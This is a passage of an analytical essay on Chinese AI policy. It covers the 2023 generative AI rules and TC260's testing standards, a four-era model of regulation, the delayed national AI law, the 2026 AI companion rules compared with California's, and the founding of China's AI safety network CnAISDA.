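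The order of signatures is weaker evidence than they suggest. China's official list of ministries puts the NDRC ahead of the other five agencies that signed after the CAC, so ordinary protocol would have placed it second regardless of its contribution. It is more telling that the NDRC signed at all. A regulation on online content does not obviously need the economic planning agency, so its involvement suggests that someone wanted the costs to industry considered.

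Other evidence supports the same conclusion. The NDRC promoted "macro-policy orientation consistency evaluations", which check new regulations for their effect on the economy and on business confidence. It also signed the rules on AI companions that took effect in July 2026, again directly after the CAC. None of this shows that NDRC officials softened the 2023 text themselves. The CAC kept its authority over what content is acceptable and how companies must control it.

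### How TC260 turned slogans into tests

The July text still left companies guessing. A developer can't measure whether a model reflects core socialist values, or know when its measures to improve training data have become "effective". TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, answered with a document on basic security requirements, which it finalized in February 2024. A developer has to do roughly the following:

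1. Sample each source of training data before and after collecting it. If more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or harmful, the developer must not use the source.
2. Have people check at least 4,000 items drawn at random from the training data. At least 98 percent must pass. Automated checks of at least a tenth of the data must reach the same rate.
3. Write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks, which range from inciting subversion to discrimination and the theft of trade secrets. The developer puts at least 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable.
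4. Ask at least 300 questions that the model should refuse to answer, and at least 300 that it should not refuse. It must refuse at least 95 percent of the first group and at most 5 percent of the second.

The last test prevents a cautious company from making its chatbot decline anything that touches on politics. The questions that a model must answer include ones about China's political system, history and culture, and its answers have to be acceptable.

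The tests also show which of the April draft's demands survived. They set numerical pass marks for political content but not for general factual accuracy, which had sounded like the draft's most radical demand. Providers need only take technical steps to improve accuracy. Singer and Sheehan call the requirements highly burdensome but think they gave developers a clearer way to comply. A company can plan for a 90 percent pass mark more easily than for an official's judgment of whether its output is "true and accurate."

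Providers of services with influence over public opinion must file them with the CAC before launch. Singer and Sheehan describe these filings as entries in the algorithm registry, but the CAC publishes a separate list for generative AI. They count 64 services in 2023 and 238 in 2024. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) adds 446 for 2025, bringing the total to 748. The CAC announced another 48 for January and February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*, and Digital Policy Alert gives 72 for March and April, which raises the total to 868. Apps that only call a model someone else has filed go through a lighter local registration, and 435 had done so by the end of 2025.

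The total of 64 for 2023 covers only about four and a half months, because the rules took effect in mid-August, so comparing it with the 238 for 2024 overstates the increase in pace. The monthly average rose from about 14 in 2023 to 20 in 2024 and 37 in 2025, then fell to 30 in the first four months of 2026. Demand was also growing quickly. Cao (2026), in *China records sharp rise in number of generative AI users*, reported 602 million users in December 2025, up 141.7 percent in a year. The CAC does not publish how many applications it refuses or how long it takes to process them, so the totals cannot show whether its standards became easier to meet.

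### Four eras

Singer and Sheehan place the 2023 rules in a cycle that began when Beijing published a national AI plan in 2017. They divide the period since then into four eras:

| Era | Lead agency | Economy and investment | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go-Go, 2017 to early 2020 | Ministry of Science and Technology | Growth around 6.5%; China's share of global AI equity funding rises from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017 | National AI plan, subsidies, few rules |
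| Crackdown, 2020 to late 2022 | CAC | Growth of 2.3% in 2020 and 8.4% in 2021 | Rules on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis; campaign against technology companies |
| Catch-Up, late 2022 to early 2025 | CAC and NDRC | Growth of 3.1% in 2022 and 5.4% in 2023; youth unemployment of 21.3% in June 2023 | Softened generative AI rules; national AI law delayed |
| Crossroads, from early 2025 | Undecided | Venture funding for AI startups down almost 50% in a year in the first quarter of 2025 | AI+ campaign; labeling rules |

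In the Go-Go Era, officials saw AI as another industry where the state could help China catch up, and they didn't want rules to get in the way. By 2020 Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition, and Alibaba and Baidu had designed their own AI chips. Many in the party thought China had caught up with the United States in important areas. The country now seemed able to bear strict rules, especially after the economy rebounded in 2021.

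ChatGPT ended that confidence. It was released weeks after the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China, and in the same month as protests against the Zero COVID lockdowns. The property market was collapsing, and some local governments could not pay salaries. The party needed growth and thought China was behind in AI, so it gave up some control.

The Chinese company DeepSeek renewed confidence in Chinese technology in January 2025 with R1, a model that performed comparably to the best American ones, but the economy had not recovered. Singer and Sheehan consider this the first time since 2017 that technological confidence and economic growth had moved in opposite directions. Strength in AI should have encouraged the leadership to tighten controls, but the weak economy should have discouraged it. Singer and Sheehan therefore made no firm forecast, but suggested that Beijing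 might impose more controls if the economy improved.

### Can four periods support the model?

The model develops an idea from Sheehan's policy funnel. In 2023 he named China's standing in AI and its growth prospects among the real-world conditions shaping the generative AI rules. The model also helps explain why officials listened to industry in 2023 and not in 2021. The funnel is good for tracing where a clause came from but explains little about that change.

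But by the paper's own account, the two factors also split during the Go-Go Era, when the economy grew steadily at around 6.5 percent, officials believed that China was behind in AI, and policy was loose. Technological confidence alone is enough to predict policy in all three completed eras. Policy was loose when confidence was low, tight when it was high, and loose again when it was low. Economic growth adds nothing to the prediction except in the middle of the Crackdown Era, which began in a year of 2.3 percent growth. Three completed cases are too few to tell whether the economy matters on its own.

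The boundaries between periods also seem clearer than they were. Singer and Sheehan describe worries about recommendation algorithms before 2020 as largely theoretical, yet the authorities had already punished Toutiao and another ByteDance app in 2018, during the supposedly permissive era. At the later boundary, the agencies signed the deep synthesis rules in November 2022, near the end of a year in which economic growth fell to 3.1 percent. Regulations take years to write, so their signing dates are weak evidence of officials' mood when they began drafting.

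Whether policy loosened depends on the comparison. The July 2023 text was looser than the April draft, but companies building chatbots faced more obligations in 2024 than in 2022, and TC260's thousands of test questions date from the Catch-Up Era. Policy was softer than the CAC had wanted but stricter than what companies had faced before. The model works only with the first comparison, and the paper does not explain why a reader should prefer it.

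They also briefly offer a different explanation for the easing. A chatbot's answer reaches one person rather than the millions who see a viral post, so a forbidden remark about Taiwan or Tiananmen would not break the party's hold on public opinion. On this view, officials relaxed because they had looked more closely at the technology and found it less dangerous to them, and confidence and growth had little to do with it.

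Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar at the University of Southern California, attributes the swings to the structure of the Chinese state. In *High Wire* (2024), she argues that top leaders depend on the agencies below them for information and enforcement. When the leaders want growth, the agencies go easy on companies, and problems build up. Once the leaders signal anger, the agencies compete to show zeal and go too far. Markets fall, business confidence suffers, and the leaders pull back. Zhang has also argued that the generative AI rules were deliberately lenient and mainly served to show industry that the state supported it.

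The two accounts explain the April draft differently. The leadership had every reason to feel weak when the CAC wrote the draft, yet it was the agency's most demanding AI regulation so far. Singer and Sheehan say regulators were at first following their established habits, which is reasonable but isn't part of their model. Zhang's account does predict the sequence, because in it an agency overreaches within its own mission and others then restrain it for the sake of growth. Her account doesn't explain the earlier rules on algorithms as well, since they grew over several years of study and drafting and don't look like a sudden burst of zeal. It is also no better at predicting when the next swing will come. But it is the stronger explanation for the events of 2023 because it accounts for both the draft and the retreat.

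### What happened after mid-2025

The growth side of policy quickly became more specific. AI+ is a campaign to spread AI through the rest of the economy, modeled on the earlier Internet+ campaign. In July 2025 Singer and Sheehan called it a "policy meme", a rallying cry that helped officials raise money and attention without assigning anyone a task. Liaoning Province had responded to the campaign by promising an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027. In August 2025 the State Council set national targets for the campaign, including more than 70 percent adoption of new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030.

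Senior leaders continued to promote AI in 2026. In February, Premier Li Qiang called for a broad effort on AI research, industry and use, according to Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for comprehensive push in AI innovation, application* (2026). In July, the Politburo told officials to pursue AI+ in depth and to improve AI governance, according to a monthly digest by the Beijing law firm Merits & Tree (2026).

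The government also tightened control. Rules requiring labels on AI-generated content took effect in September 2025. In April 2026 the CAC began a campaign against AI misuse, looking for models that companies had not filed, weak content filters, poisoned training data and missing labels. According to Merits & Tree, by early July officials had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps and agents, removed over six million pieces of content and taken down nine open-source datasets. New rules on AI companions took effect that month.

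In its report to the legislature on 2025, the NDRC (2026) wrote that China had rarely in many years faced "such a grave and complex landscape". Control expanded even without the economic recovery that was supposed to allow it, which counts against the economic half of the model.

A defender of the model could reply that most of these controls put little burden on the industry. Officials went after unfiled apps, fakes and bad data, but did not stop anyone from training a large AI model. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which had 2.8 trillion parameters and was then the largest open model in the world. Funding had also become easier to raise, at least for the leading companies. Zhipu, another AI developer, raised about HK$31.4 billion in a single share sale that month. So weak growth may have influenced which controls the government chose, even if it did not prevent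 them. But the model would then be compatible with tightening, loosening or both at once, so it could no longer be used to forecast policy.

A simpler explanation may be that Beijing has pursued both aims throughout. The CAC's job is to police content, while the NDRC and local governments are responsible for promoting industry. In the second half of 2026, several provinces and cities were drafting AI laws that combine the two. *AI立法地方探路* (2026), an article in the Xinhua news weekly 瞭望, reports that all these drafts have "promotion" of the industry in their titles but contain firmer safety duties than the first local AI laws of 2022. Jiangsu's draft would require providers to explain algorithmic decisions in fields such as medicine and finance to the people affected. Hangzhou's supports the AI industry at length but also directs officials to guard against companies using AI as a pretext for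 layoffs.

### The national AI law that hasn't come

In June 2023, the State Council announced that it would prepare a draft AI law to submit to the legislature. In his 2023 paper, Sheehan expected a broad "capstone" law built on the earlier regulations, much as the Cybersecurity Law of 2017 had followed years of narrow internet rules. He thought a draft could appear in late 2023 or in 2024, followed by six to eighteen months of revision. At the slowest pace he projected, the law would have been ready by the middle of 2026.

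Sheehan was not alone in expecting a comprehensive AI law. By August 2023 Chinese scholars had written a model law, which a group of analysts discussed in DigiChina's *Forum* (2023). No official draft followed in 2023 or 2024, and 瞭望 confirms that China still had no comprehensive AI law in October 2026. Sheehan's timetable was wrong, though he had written "could" and warned that there were no firm deadlines. Singer and Sheehan later explained that the government had put the law off during the Catch-Up Era and amended its existing rules instead. That explains the delay until early 2025, when DeepSeek restored the leadership's confidence, but not the nearly two years since.

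Official signals about an AI law were mixed in 2026. In March the chairman of the legislature's Standing Committee promised only more research on AI legislation, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions* (2026). The official summary of the year's legislative agenda, which China's State Council (2026) put on its website in May, includes bills on childcare and finance but none on AI. On the same day, the State Council's own plan promised to accelerate "comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of artificial intelligence", in the National Law Review's translation. In late July an NDRC spokesman said that work on the AI law would speed up, the technology site IT Home (2026) reported. In early November the Standing Committee adopted laws on cross-border corruption, public-interest litigation and Antarctic activities, according to Xinhua's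 *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

The wording of the State Council's promise, and the fact that the NDRC was speaking about the law, suggest that the law may be as much about industrial development as about restraint. Sheehan's 2023 paper had identified the Ministry of Science and Technology as the agency most likely to gain influence alongside the CAC.

A capstone may also be less necessary than it was in 2023. In *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), lawyers at the firm Han Kun consider the regulatory system largely complete without one. Two legal scholars defend the slow approach in China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), arguing that risks vary too much between industries for one general law to be precise, and that courts and local pilot schemes should supply experience first. Their priorities for the next three to five years include moving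 the rules on algorithm registration and security assessment into higher-level legislation.

Some questions are hard to settle without national legislation. The CAC and its partners can regulate services, but experts interviewed by 瞭望 want national legislation to decide who is liable when AI injures someone, and who owns the data that goes into a model and the material it produces.

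## The rules on AI companions: a forecast that can be checked

While China's national AI law remained pending, the CAC kept regulating AI one use at a time. On December 27, 2025, it published draft rules for "anthropomorphic" AI, meaning services that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with their users. These include AI companions, which are chatbots that play a friend, a lover or a dead relative. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, analyzed the draft and predicted how two parts of it would change. The final text was published on April 10, 2026, so their predictions can now be checked against it.

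Singer and Sheehan see the draft as a large step beyond China's early AI rules, which mostly extended existing controls on internet content. The draft focused on addiction and other psychological harm. The government already limited how long minors could play video games, but it had never applied such measures to AI in any detail. Chinese policy experts were worried by mostly American cases. They often cited a Florida teenager who killed himself after becoming attached to a Character.ai chatbot, and his mother's lawsuit against the company. In September 2025, a Chinese standards body included dependence on anthropomorphic AI in its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, an influential catalog of AI risks. The draft rules followed three months later.

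The government was also promoting these products. The State Council's AI+ plan called for faster development of companion AI, as an official at a state research institute pointed out in a commentary released with the draft. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* summarizes the commentary and translates the draft.

### What the draft demanded

The most burdensome duty concerned training data. A provider could not train a model on users' chats unless each user gave separate consent, a specific agreement to that use. Existing Chinese standards let companies use chats by default as long as users could opt out, and nearly all companies did so. Geopolitechs expected the change to make such data almost impossible to obtain. That sounds right, since few people look for a setting that lets a company train a model on their private conversations.

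Providers also had to assess users' emotions and their dependence on the service, and to intervene if they found extreme emotions or signs of addiction. A pop-up had to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use. Companion services had to stop as soon as a user asked to leave. The draft required companies to protect privacy while doing this, but a company can hardly judge whether someone depends on a chatbot without closely monitoring their most intimate conversations.

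If a user explicitly raised suicide or self-harm, a human operator had to take over the conversation, and the provider had to contact a guardian or emergency contact. Singer and Sheehan called the takeover striking and logistically complicated. They also cited the scholar Jeremy Daum's objection that a stranger suddenly appearing in a conversation the user believed was private could make the crisis worse.

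Under the draft, minors needed a guardian's consent to use "emotional companionship services", a term it left undefined. Guardians could block particular characters, limit spending, read summaries of a child's use and have the chat history deleted. Services also had to switch suspected minors into a restricted "minor mode". The draft banned AI that imitated an elderly user's relatives.

### Pairing a rule with a standard

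The draft did not explain how to tell an emotional interaction from an ordinary one. Singer and Sheehan see such gaps as part of how China now regulates AI, with the regulation staying general and a technical standard supplying the definitions and tests. For the 2023 generative AI rules, TC260's document supplied these some months later.

The 2025 regulation on labeling AI-generated content made labels a legal duty, and a mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, set out the technical details. The standard was ready when the CAC released the regulation, so companies could start building the labels as soon as they read about the duty. Both took effect on September 1, 2025. Zhang Linghan, the legal scholar who had argued for development in 2023, welcomed this approach as a move from principles to "refined regulation". She was writing in an officially sanctioned commentary, so her praise is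 better evidence of what the authorities hoped for than of how well the labels work.

Labels are an easy case for this method because an inspector can check a file for one. Emotional dependence has no such marker, so a standard for it has to turn a psychological judgment into something an engineer can test. If the definition is wrong, companies will still build to it precisely. TC260 had already called for submissions for a companion standard when Singer and Sheehan wrote. SESEC, which follows Chinese standards for European industry, also expected one, reasoning that a high-level regulation is poorly suited to numerical thresholds.

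### Hong Yanqing's test on one conversation

Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar and member of TC260, proposed a test for whether a dialogue is an emotional interaction and therefore covered by the regulation. As Singer and Sheehan summarize it, a dialogue qualifies if at least two of three conditions are met: the system has emotion recognition switched on, what it recognizes affects its answers, and it shows a "structured empathetic style".

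Suppose a woman asks a general-purpose chatbot to shorten a cover letter. She adds that this is her fortieth application and that she now cries before opening her email. Whether the rules cover the exchange depends on how the chatbot responds to that remark. A structured empathetic style presumably means a set pattern, such as naming the user's feeling, reassuring her and inviting her to say more.

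| What the chatbot does | Recognition switched on | Recognition affects answer | Empathetic style | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortens the letter and does not check for emotion | No | No | No | No |
| Detects distress and logs it, but only shortens the letter | Yes | No | No | No |
| Detects distress and briefly suggests leaving the letter until tomorrow | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Detects distress, names the feeling, reassures her and asks her to say more | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
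| Does not check for emotion, but follows a sympathetic script in every reply | No | No | Yes | No |

The last row shows a weakness in the test. Emotion recognition can't affect an answer if it is switched off, so a system without it can never meet more than one condition. In effect, the test requires active recognition plus either of the other two conditions. A company could avoid meeting the test by turning recognition off and keeping the warm tone, even though a lonely user may get attached to the tone alone. The company would also have a reason not to look for distress, although the draft was meant to make companion services look for it.

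The condition is hard to apply to language models anyway. A model can respond to sadness in a message without a separate emotion detector, because it learned from text in which people do so. If that counts as recognition, nearly every chatbot always has it switched on, but if only a dedicated detector counts, many companions may fall outside the rules. Hong's proposal is still more useful than the draft's definition because it gives officials and companies something specific to argue about. Singer and Sheehan note that he also discusses its pitfalls.

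### From the draft to the final text

The CAC had published the draft alone. Four other agencies joined it for the final version: the NDRC, the industry and information technology ministry, the public security ministry and the market regulator. The rules took effect on July 15, 2026. Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* (2026) translates the final text, which differs from the draft on these points:

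| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final text, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with users | Only services with "continuous" emotional interaction; customer service, question answering, work, education and research tools are exempt if they don't involve it |
| Training on chats | Separate consent for all user interaction data | Separate consent only for interaction data that is sensitive personal information |
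| User raises self-harm | Human takes over; provider contacts guardian or emergency contact | Provider takes "necessary intervention measures" and contacts guardian or emergency contact |
| Minors | Guardian must consent to emotional companionship services | No virtual partners or relatives for anyone under 18; guardian must consent to other covered services for children under 14 |
| Elderly users | No imitation of their relatives | Safety warnings and guidance, but no such ban |
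| After two hours | Prompt to stop for a while | Reminder of the time spent |
| Fines in the regulation itself | None | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for serious cases or refusal to correct; 100,000 to 200,000 if someone's life or health suffers |

The change on consent is large for ordinary chatbots but smaller for companions, because people tell companions about their depression and medication. Chinese privacy law treats health information as sensitive, along with all personal information about children under 14. A provider that wants to train on conversations containing such information must still ask for consent or find a reliable way to remove the sensitive parts.

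The new wording on self-harm no longer brings a stranger into the conversation, but it doesn't fully answer Daum's objection. A user who thought they were confiding in a machine may now learn that the company has called their mother. That call will save some users' lives, but other users' families may be part of the problem. The rules leave it to the provider to tell these cases apart, which it may not be able to do.

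*China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), an issue of the newsletter AI Safety in China from the Chinese group Concordia AI, concludes that the final text is softer on industry but stricter on child protection. The ban on virtual partners and relatives for minors supports this. But the newsletter also counts parental consent for children under 14 as a stricter rule, although the draft had required a guardian's consent for every minor who used a companionship service. A 16-year-old can now use a covered service without a parent's consent, as long as it doesn't simulate a partner or relative. The final text also drops the draft's explicit right for parents to have a child's chat history deleted. Geopolitechs had warned about that clause in December, asking what a company should do if a 15-year-old objected to losing years of conversations.

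### How good were the predictions?

Singer and Sheehan called the consent rule "a prime candidate for being softened or removed entirely", and the agencies softened it. Singer and Sheehan also doubted that the CAC would impose such strict requirements on every chatbot in China, and the final text exempts most everyday uses.

Neither prediction was very difficult. After the CAC's retreat over generative AI in 2023, it was a good bet, even without a close reading of the new draft, that the costliest clause would be cut back. Geopolitechs had singled out the same consent clause in December, and Concordia AI says that it too had expected the hardest requirements to go. The timing also helped. Singer and Sheehan described the CAC as still collecting feedback when they published on February 26, but the deadline for comments had been January 25, so companies had already had their chance to complain.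 Singer and Sheehan also gave no probabilities, so readers can't tell whether they were 60 or 95 percent confident.

Some changes in the final text would have been more impressive to foresee. Singer and Sheehan described the problems with human takeover but did not predict that regulators would drop it. They also did not expect the new fines or the ban on virtual partners for minors, which Geopolitechs considers the sharpest red line in the regulation. A forecast based only on the tendency of Chinese AI rules to get milder between draft and final text would have missed all of the tightening.

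Their reasoning held up better. They expected the CAC to protect Chinese competitiveness, and the clauses it cut back were the ones that threatened the whole industry's access to data and its operating costs. The ban on virtual partners mainly hurts companies that sell companionship to teenagers, which matter much less in the competition with American models. This pattern fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, since officials may have dropped human takeover simply because they came to agree with Daum.

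Singer and Sheehan also suggested, more tentatively, that regulators might define the scope by a chatbot's behavior rather than by product type. The final text combines the two, exempting named product types only if they don't provide continuous emotional interaction. The woman with the cover letter would probably stay outside the rules after one bad evening, whatever the result under Hong's test. If she came back every night for three months to talk about her life, the answer would be less clear, because the text doesn't define "continuous".

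Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026), writing in Sun Yat-sen University's social science journal, criticize the final rules for loose definitions and for not separating the duties of direct and indirect providers. They also want regulators to consider a user's mental state when deciding who is vulnerable. The rules' special protections mainly cover the young and the old, so a severely depressed 30-year-old gets only the standard adult protections until the system detects a crisis.

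### What companies did in July

The largest companies decided to remove user-built characters rather than test the limits of the rules. Tencent removed them from its Yuanbao app on June 30. ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen told users in early July that they would remove theirs on July 15, the day the rules took effect. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026) puts monthly active users in March at roughly 345 million for Doubao and 166 million for Qwen, though only some of those people used the characters. The general-purpose assistants kept running, so the prediction about scope held in practice as well as on paper.

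The companies shut down only chatbots with a fixed character, but some English-language reports said they were shutting down "AI agents", a term that suggests software that books flights or writes code. *China's Anthropomorphic-AI Rules and the Removal of Companion Chatbots* (Maynard, 2026) attributes the confusion to the Chinese word *zhinengti*, which Chinese companies use both for these chatbots and for agents that carry out tasks.

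The removals probably went further than the law required. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI platforms to remove persona chatbots* (2026), people also used these characters for language learning and for writing scenes. The rules exempt education, as long as it involves no continuous emotional interaction, but checking millions of user-made characters one by one would have cost far more than deleting them all. The authorities' power to order a service to stop can explain this caution, while the fines, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), are too small to explain it in companies this size.

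The rules may not have been the only reason. Ma and Zhang (2026) reported in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents*, for the state-run Global Times, that Doubao attributed the closure to "product adjustment". An industry observer told them that the companies may also have wanted to spend less on features that made little money. Given the timing, the regulation very probably played a part, but it may have hastened a decision that was already attractive.

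Users had about ten days' notice. On the social platform Rednote, some mourned characters that they had modeled on dead relatives and trained over years to speak like them. Others were angry at losing a companion they had come to see as a lover, while some parents were relieved. These social media posts show that some people suffered a real loss, but not how many. Doubao let people export their conversations before it deleted the data on October 15. The rules require a provider to announce a closure in advance, but they set no minimum notice and include nothing about helping people who depend on the service, which is odd for a regulation about emotional dependence.

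ByteDance sent Doubao's users to Maoxiang, its separate companion app. Just Security found only a statement in Maoxiang's privacy policy that the platform "may" require age verification. Minor mode leaves four characters available: a physics teacher, a homework helper, an English teacher and a tutor in classical Chinese. This is a strict limit for children the app identifies, but a child can register with an adult's phone number or identity number. Smaller companion apps also kept operating. If users moved to them, the rules may have shifted emotional dependence from closely watched companies to less careful ones.

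### China's prescriptions and California's lawsuits

California passed a law on AI companions, SB 243, before China released its draft rules. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October 2025. Singer and Sheehan compare the two and find that both require companies to tell users they are talking to a machine and to have chatbots direct people at risk of suicide toward help. They think some of the overlap may be deliberate, because Chinese AI policy experts follow American laws closely and borrow what they find useful.

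Singer and Sheehan also compare the break reminders, which come after two hours in China and three in California. This comparison makes the laws look more alike than they are. California requires the reminder only for users the company knows to be minors, as Just Security points out, while China requires it for everyone. The Chinese rules also forbid companies from aiming to make users of any age dependent, while California's law concentrates on children, suicide and disclosure.

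The larger difference is in enforcement. On self-harm, California gives companies considerable freedom to choose their methods but requires them to disclose what they do, and it lets injured users sue for damages. The Chinese rules prescribe more of the safeguards. A provider must submit a safety assessment to the provincial internet regulator when it launches a service, and again when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. App stores must check the paperwork. Citizens can complain, but the CAC and its partner agencies handle most of the enforcement.

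A lawsuit usually requires a serious injury, a family willing to sue and evidence that the chatbot caused the harm, so it comes too late for the first victim. The threat of damages may still make companies careful, and it leaves them free to find better safeguards than a legislature would have thought of. Central oversight can act before anyone dies, but it rewards companies for satisfying the regulator, which they can do by deleting every character, whether or not that helps the people who were talking to them.

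Singer and Sheehan cautiously suggest that liability may work better for ongoing harms to individuals, and technical prescription for larger-scale threats. That would favor California's reliance on liability for companions, though they don't draw this conclusion. It seems doubtful at least for harms from dependence. After a suicide, a court has a date, a victim and a transcript to consider. A man who gradually stops seeing his friends because his chatbot is easier company is also harmed, but few lawyers would take his case. If prescription has an advantage in regulating companions, it is with slow harms like this.

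The two authors describe the laws as parallel experiments. As experiments they are badly controlled, because the countries differ in their apps, family life, mental health care and willingness to sue. A simple comparison of Chinese and Californian suicide rates would reveal almost nothing about the rules. Better evidence would come from comparisons within each country:

- In China, researchers could follow people who lost a character in July and similar people who never had one. If the former users spent less time with chatbots and more with other people, the rules would look successful. If they moved to another companion app, or became lonelier, the case for abrupt removal would be much weaker.
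- In the United States, Oregon and Washington have companion laws that take effect on January 1, 2027. Until then, teenagers there are a reasonable comparison group for those in California, unless companies introduced the same safeguards everywhere.
- A platform could vary the break reminder at random among adults in places where no law fixes it, and measure whether people stop, come back an hour later or just dismiss the pop-up.

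Most of the data for such studies belongs to the companies. Chinese providers' safety assessments must cover users' ages, time spent and the handling of crises, which gives regulators useful records. But dependence is not a separate category in those assessments, and the rules don't require anyone to publish them. American lawsuits can force companies to make internal documents public, but only about cases that have already gone wrong, and a settlement can end a case before a court decides what caused the harm. The Florida mother's suit, which Chinese experts cited most, ended in a settlement.

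## China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes

China's rules on feeds, chatbots and companions deal with harms that AI products already cause. The worry that future systems could escape human control or help someone build a biological weapon entered Chinese policy later, mostly through scientists. In August 2024, Sheehan's *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* presented evidence that influential people in China had begun to share this worry. Six months later, a group of Chinese institutions launched CnAISDA. Analysts still disagree about what it can do and why Beijing wanted it.

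### Scientists' warnings and a party decision

The earliest strong example in Sheehan's article is a 2021 paper by Wen Gao, the director of a major Chinese AI lab, and his colleagues. They argued that an AI able to improve itself could set off an "intelligence explosion", with catastrophic results unless people had prepared countermeasures. Western researchers had made this argument long before, but Gao advised the government and, as of 2024, was the only scientist to have led a Politburo study session on AI.

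After ChatGPT's release, more prominent people in China began warning about AI's dangers. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. In October 2023, he and the policy scholar Xue Lan joined the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in a paper warning that unchecked AI could lead to human extinction. They asked large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. The same month, Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative called for AI to remain under human control, a phrase that a government advisory committee chaired by Xue had used two years earlier. In November, China signed the Bletchley Declaration on frontier AI at Britain's AI Safety Summit.

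Sheehan cautioned that this evidence was limited. The declaration required nothing of its signatories, and signing it kept China involved in international discussions. Chinese universities were producing more technical research on safety, but the companies building the models published little. The scientists also disagreed. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, Gao described human-level AI as a distant possibility, while Yao and Zhou Bowen, the head of the state-affiliated Shanghai AI Lab, wanted researchers to urgently shift toward safety work.

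Later that month, the party's leaders issued the decision of their Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for five years. In one clause, they called for what Sheehan translates as an "AI safety supervision and regulation system". Because *anquan* is ambiguous, he looked at where the clause appeared. It was in a passage on public security that also covered disaster relief, food and drug safety, and biosecurity, while the leaders addressed their concerns about AI-generated content in another section. He concluded that the clause was not about censorship and that the leaders seemed to be thinking of large-scale threats to the public.

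Sheehan's argument from the clause's position works well against the censorship reading but helps less in choosing among the others. The clause directly follows one on cybersecurity, and an official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and "the norms of international relations". The commentary closest to Western ideas of AI safety was a *People's Daily* op-ed by an official in Jiangsu Province, which called for research on "frontier safety technology". The leaders could have been thinking of a hacked power grid as easily as a rogue model. Sheehan acknowledged that the clause was unclear and proposed watching what the government built. If regulators made developers test for frontier risks, that would be a good sign, and a Chinese AI safety institute would be a stronger one.

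### CnAISDA's members and missing budget

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and party documents. It describes a competition during 2024 to become China's institute. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai founded their own organizations, and websites appeared claiming to represent a national one. The uncertainty ended in February 2025, when CnAISDA launched on the sidelines of the Paris AI Action Summit.

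It has eight members:

- Tsinghua University and Peking University
- the Shanghai AI Lab, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which are research institutes
- the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation
- two bodies under the industry ministry: CAICT (the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology) and CCID (the China Center for Information Industry Development)

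Most of the members were already doing this kind of work. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a survey from October 2024, identified five Chinese bodies as the most promising counterparts to the foreign institutes. All but one, the standards committee TC260, are members or parts of members. CCID is the exception among the members, with little record in AI safety. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support or represent the interests of industry. The dedicated safety institutes that groups in Beijing and Shanghai founded in 2024 are not among the members, as DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) noted at the launch.

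CnAISDA's address and telephone number are Tsinghua's, and three people at the university matter most in the study. Yao brings scientific authority and has been blunt with Chinese audiences, saying at the 2024 conference in Shanghai that if people did nothing about AI, "we are going to be eliminated". Xue advises the State Council and connects the scientists with policymakers. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, runs Tsinghua's center for international security. The CnAISDA website doesn't mention her, but she told the Paris audience, and then readers of the *South China Morning Post*, that CnAISDA was China's equivalent of the other institutes.

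The British institute began with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. It tests models directly, for example to see whether they help a novice launch a cyberattack. Singer and colleagues found no staff, research team or budget dedicated to CnAISDA, and its website was only in English. CAICT, the Shanghai AI Lab and BAAI run their own safety tests, though the researchers call the quality of these tests "sometimes unclear".

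CnAISDA's main job is to represent China abroad. Carnegie's researchers attribute this partly to domestic politics. Making CnAISDA a network spared the government from choosing among competing institutions, and a body with no power over developers could not slow them down when the leadership wanted growth. The network structure alone is not evidence of bad faith, since Canada, France and India also spread their institutes' work across existing organizations, but CnAISDA's lack of money is more telling.

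The association's English name puts "safety" before "development", while its Chinese name reverses the order. The document its founders presented in Paris, which Singer and colleagues reprint in both languages, also differs between versions. The English text proposes "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, while the Chinese text proposes early warnings but doesn't mention thresholds. A one-word difference in translation proves little, but the word matters because a threshold is what would require a developer to stop and act.

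### Did ideas build it, or diplomacy?

The study credits CnAISDA to "policy entrepreneurs", people who use their standing and connections to promote a policy until officials are ready to adopt it. Its account goes roughly like this:

1. From the late 2010s, a small number of Chinese scientists worried about catastrophic risks from AI.
2. In 2023, they signed statements and attended summits with well-known foreign colleagues, which made the subject respectable in China.
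3. The new British and American institutes gave them a model to copy and gave officials a reason to want something similar.
4. They adapted the model to the party's priorities by using existing institutions, adding "development" to the name and leaving companies alone.
5. The government gave its support.

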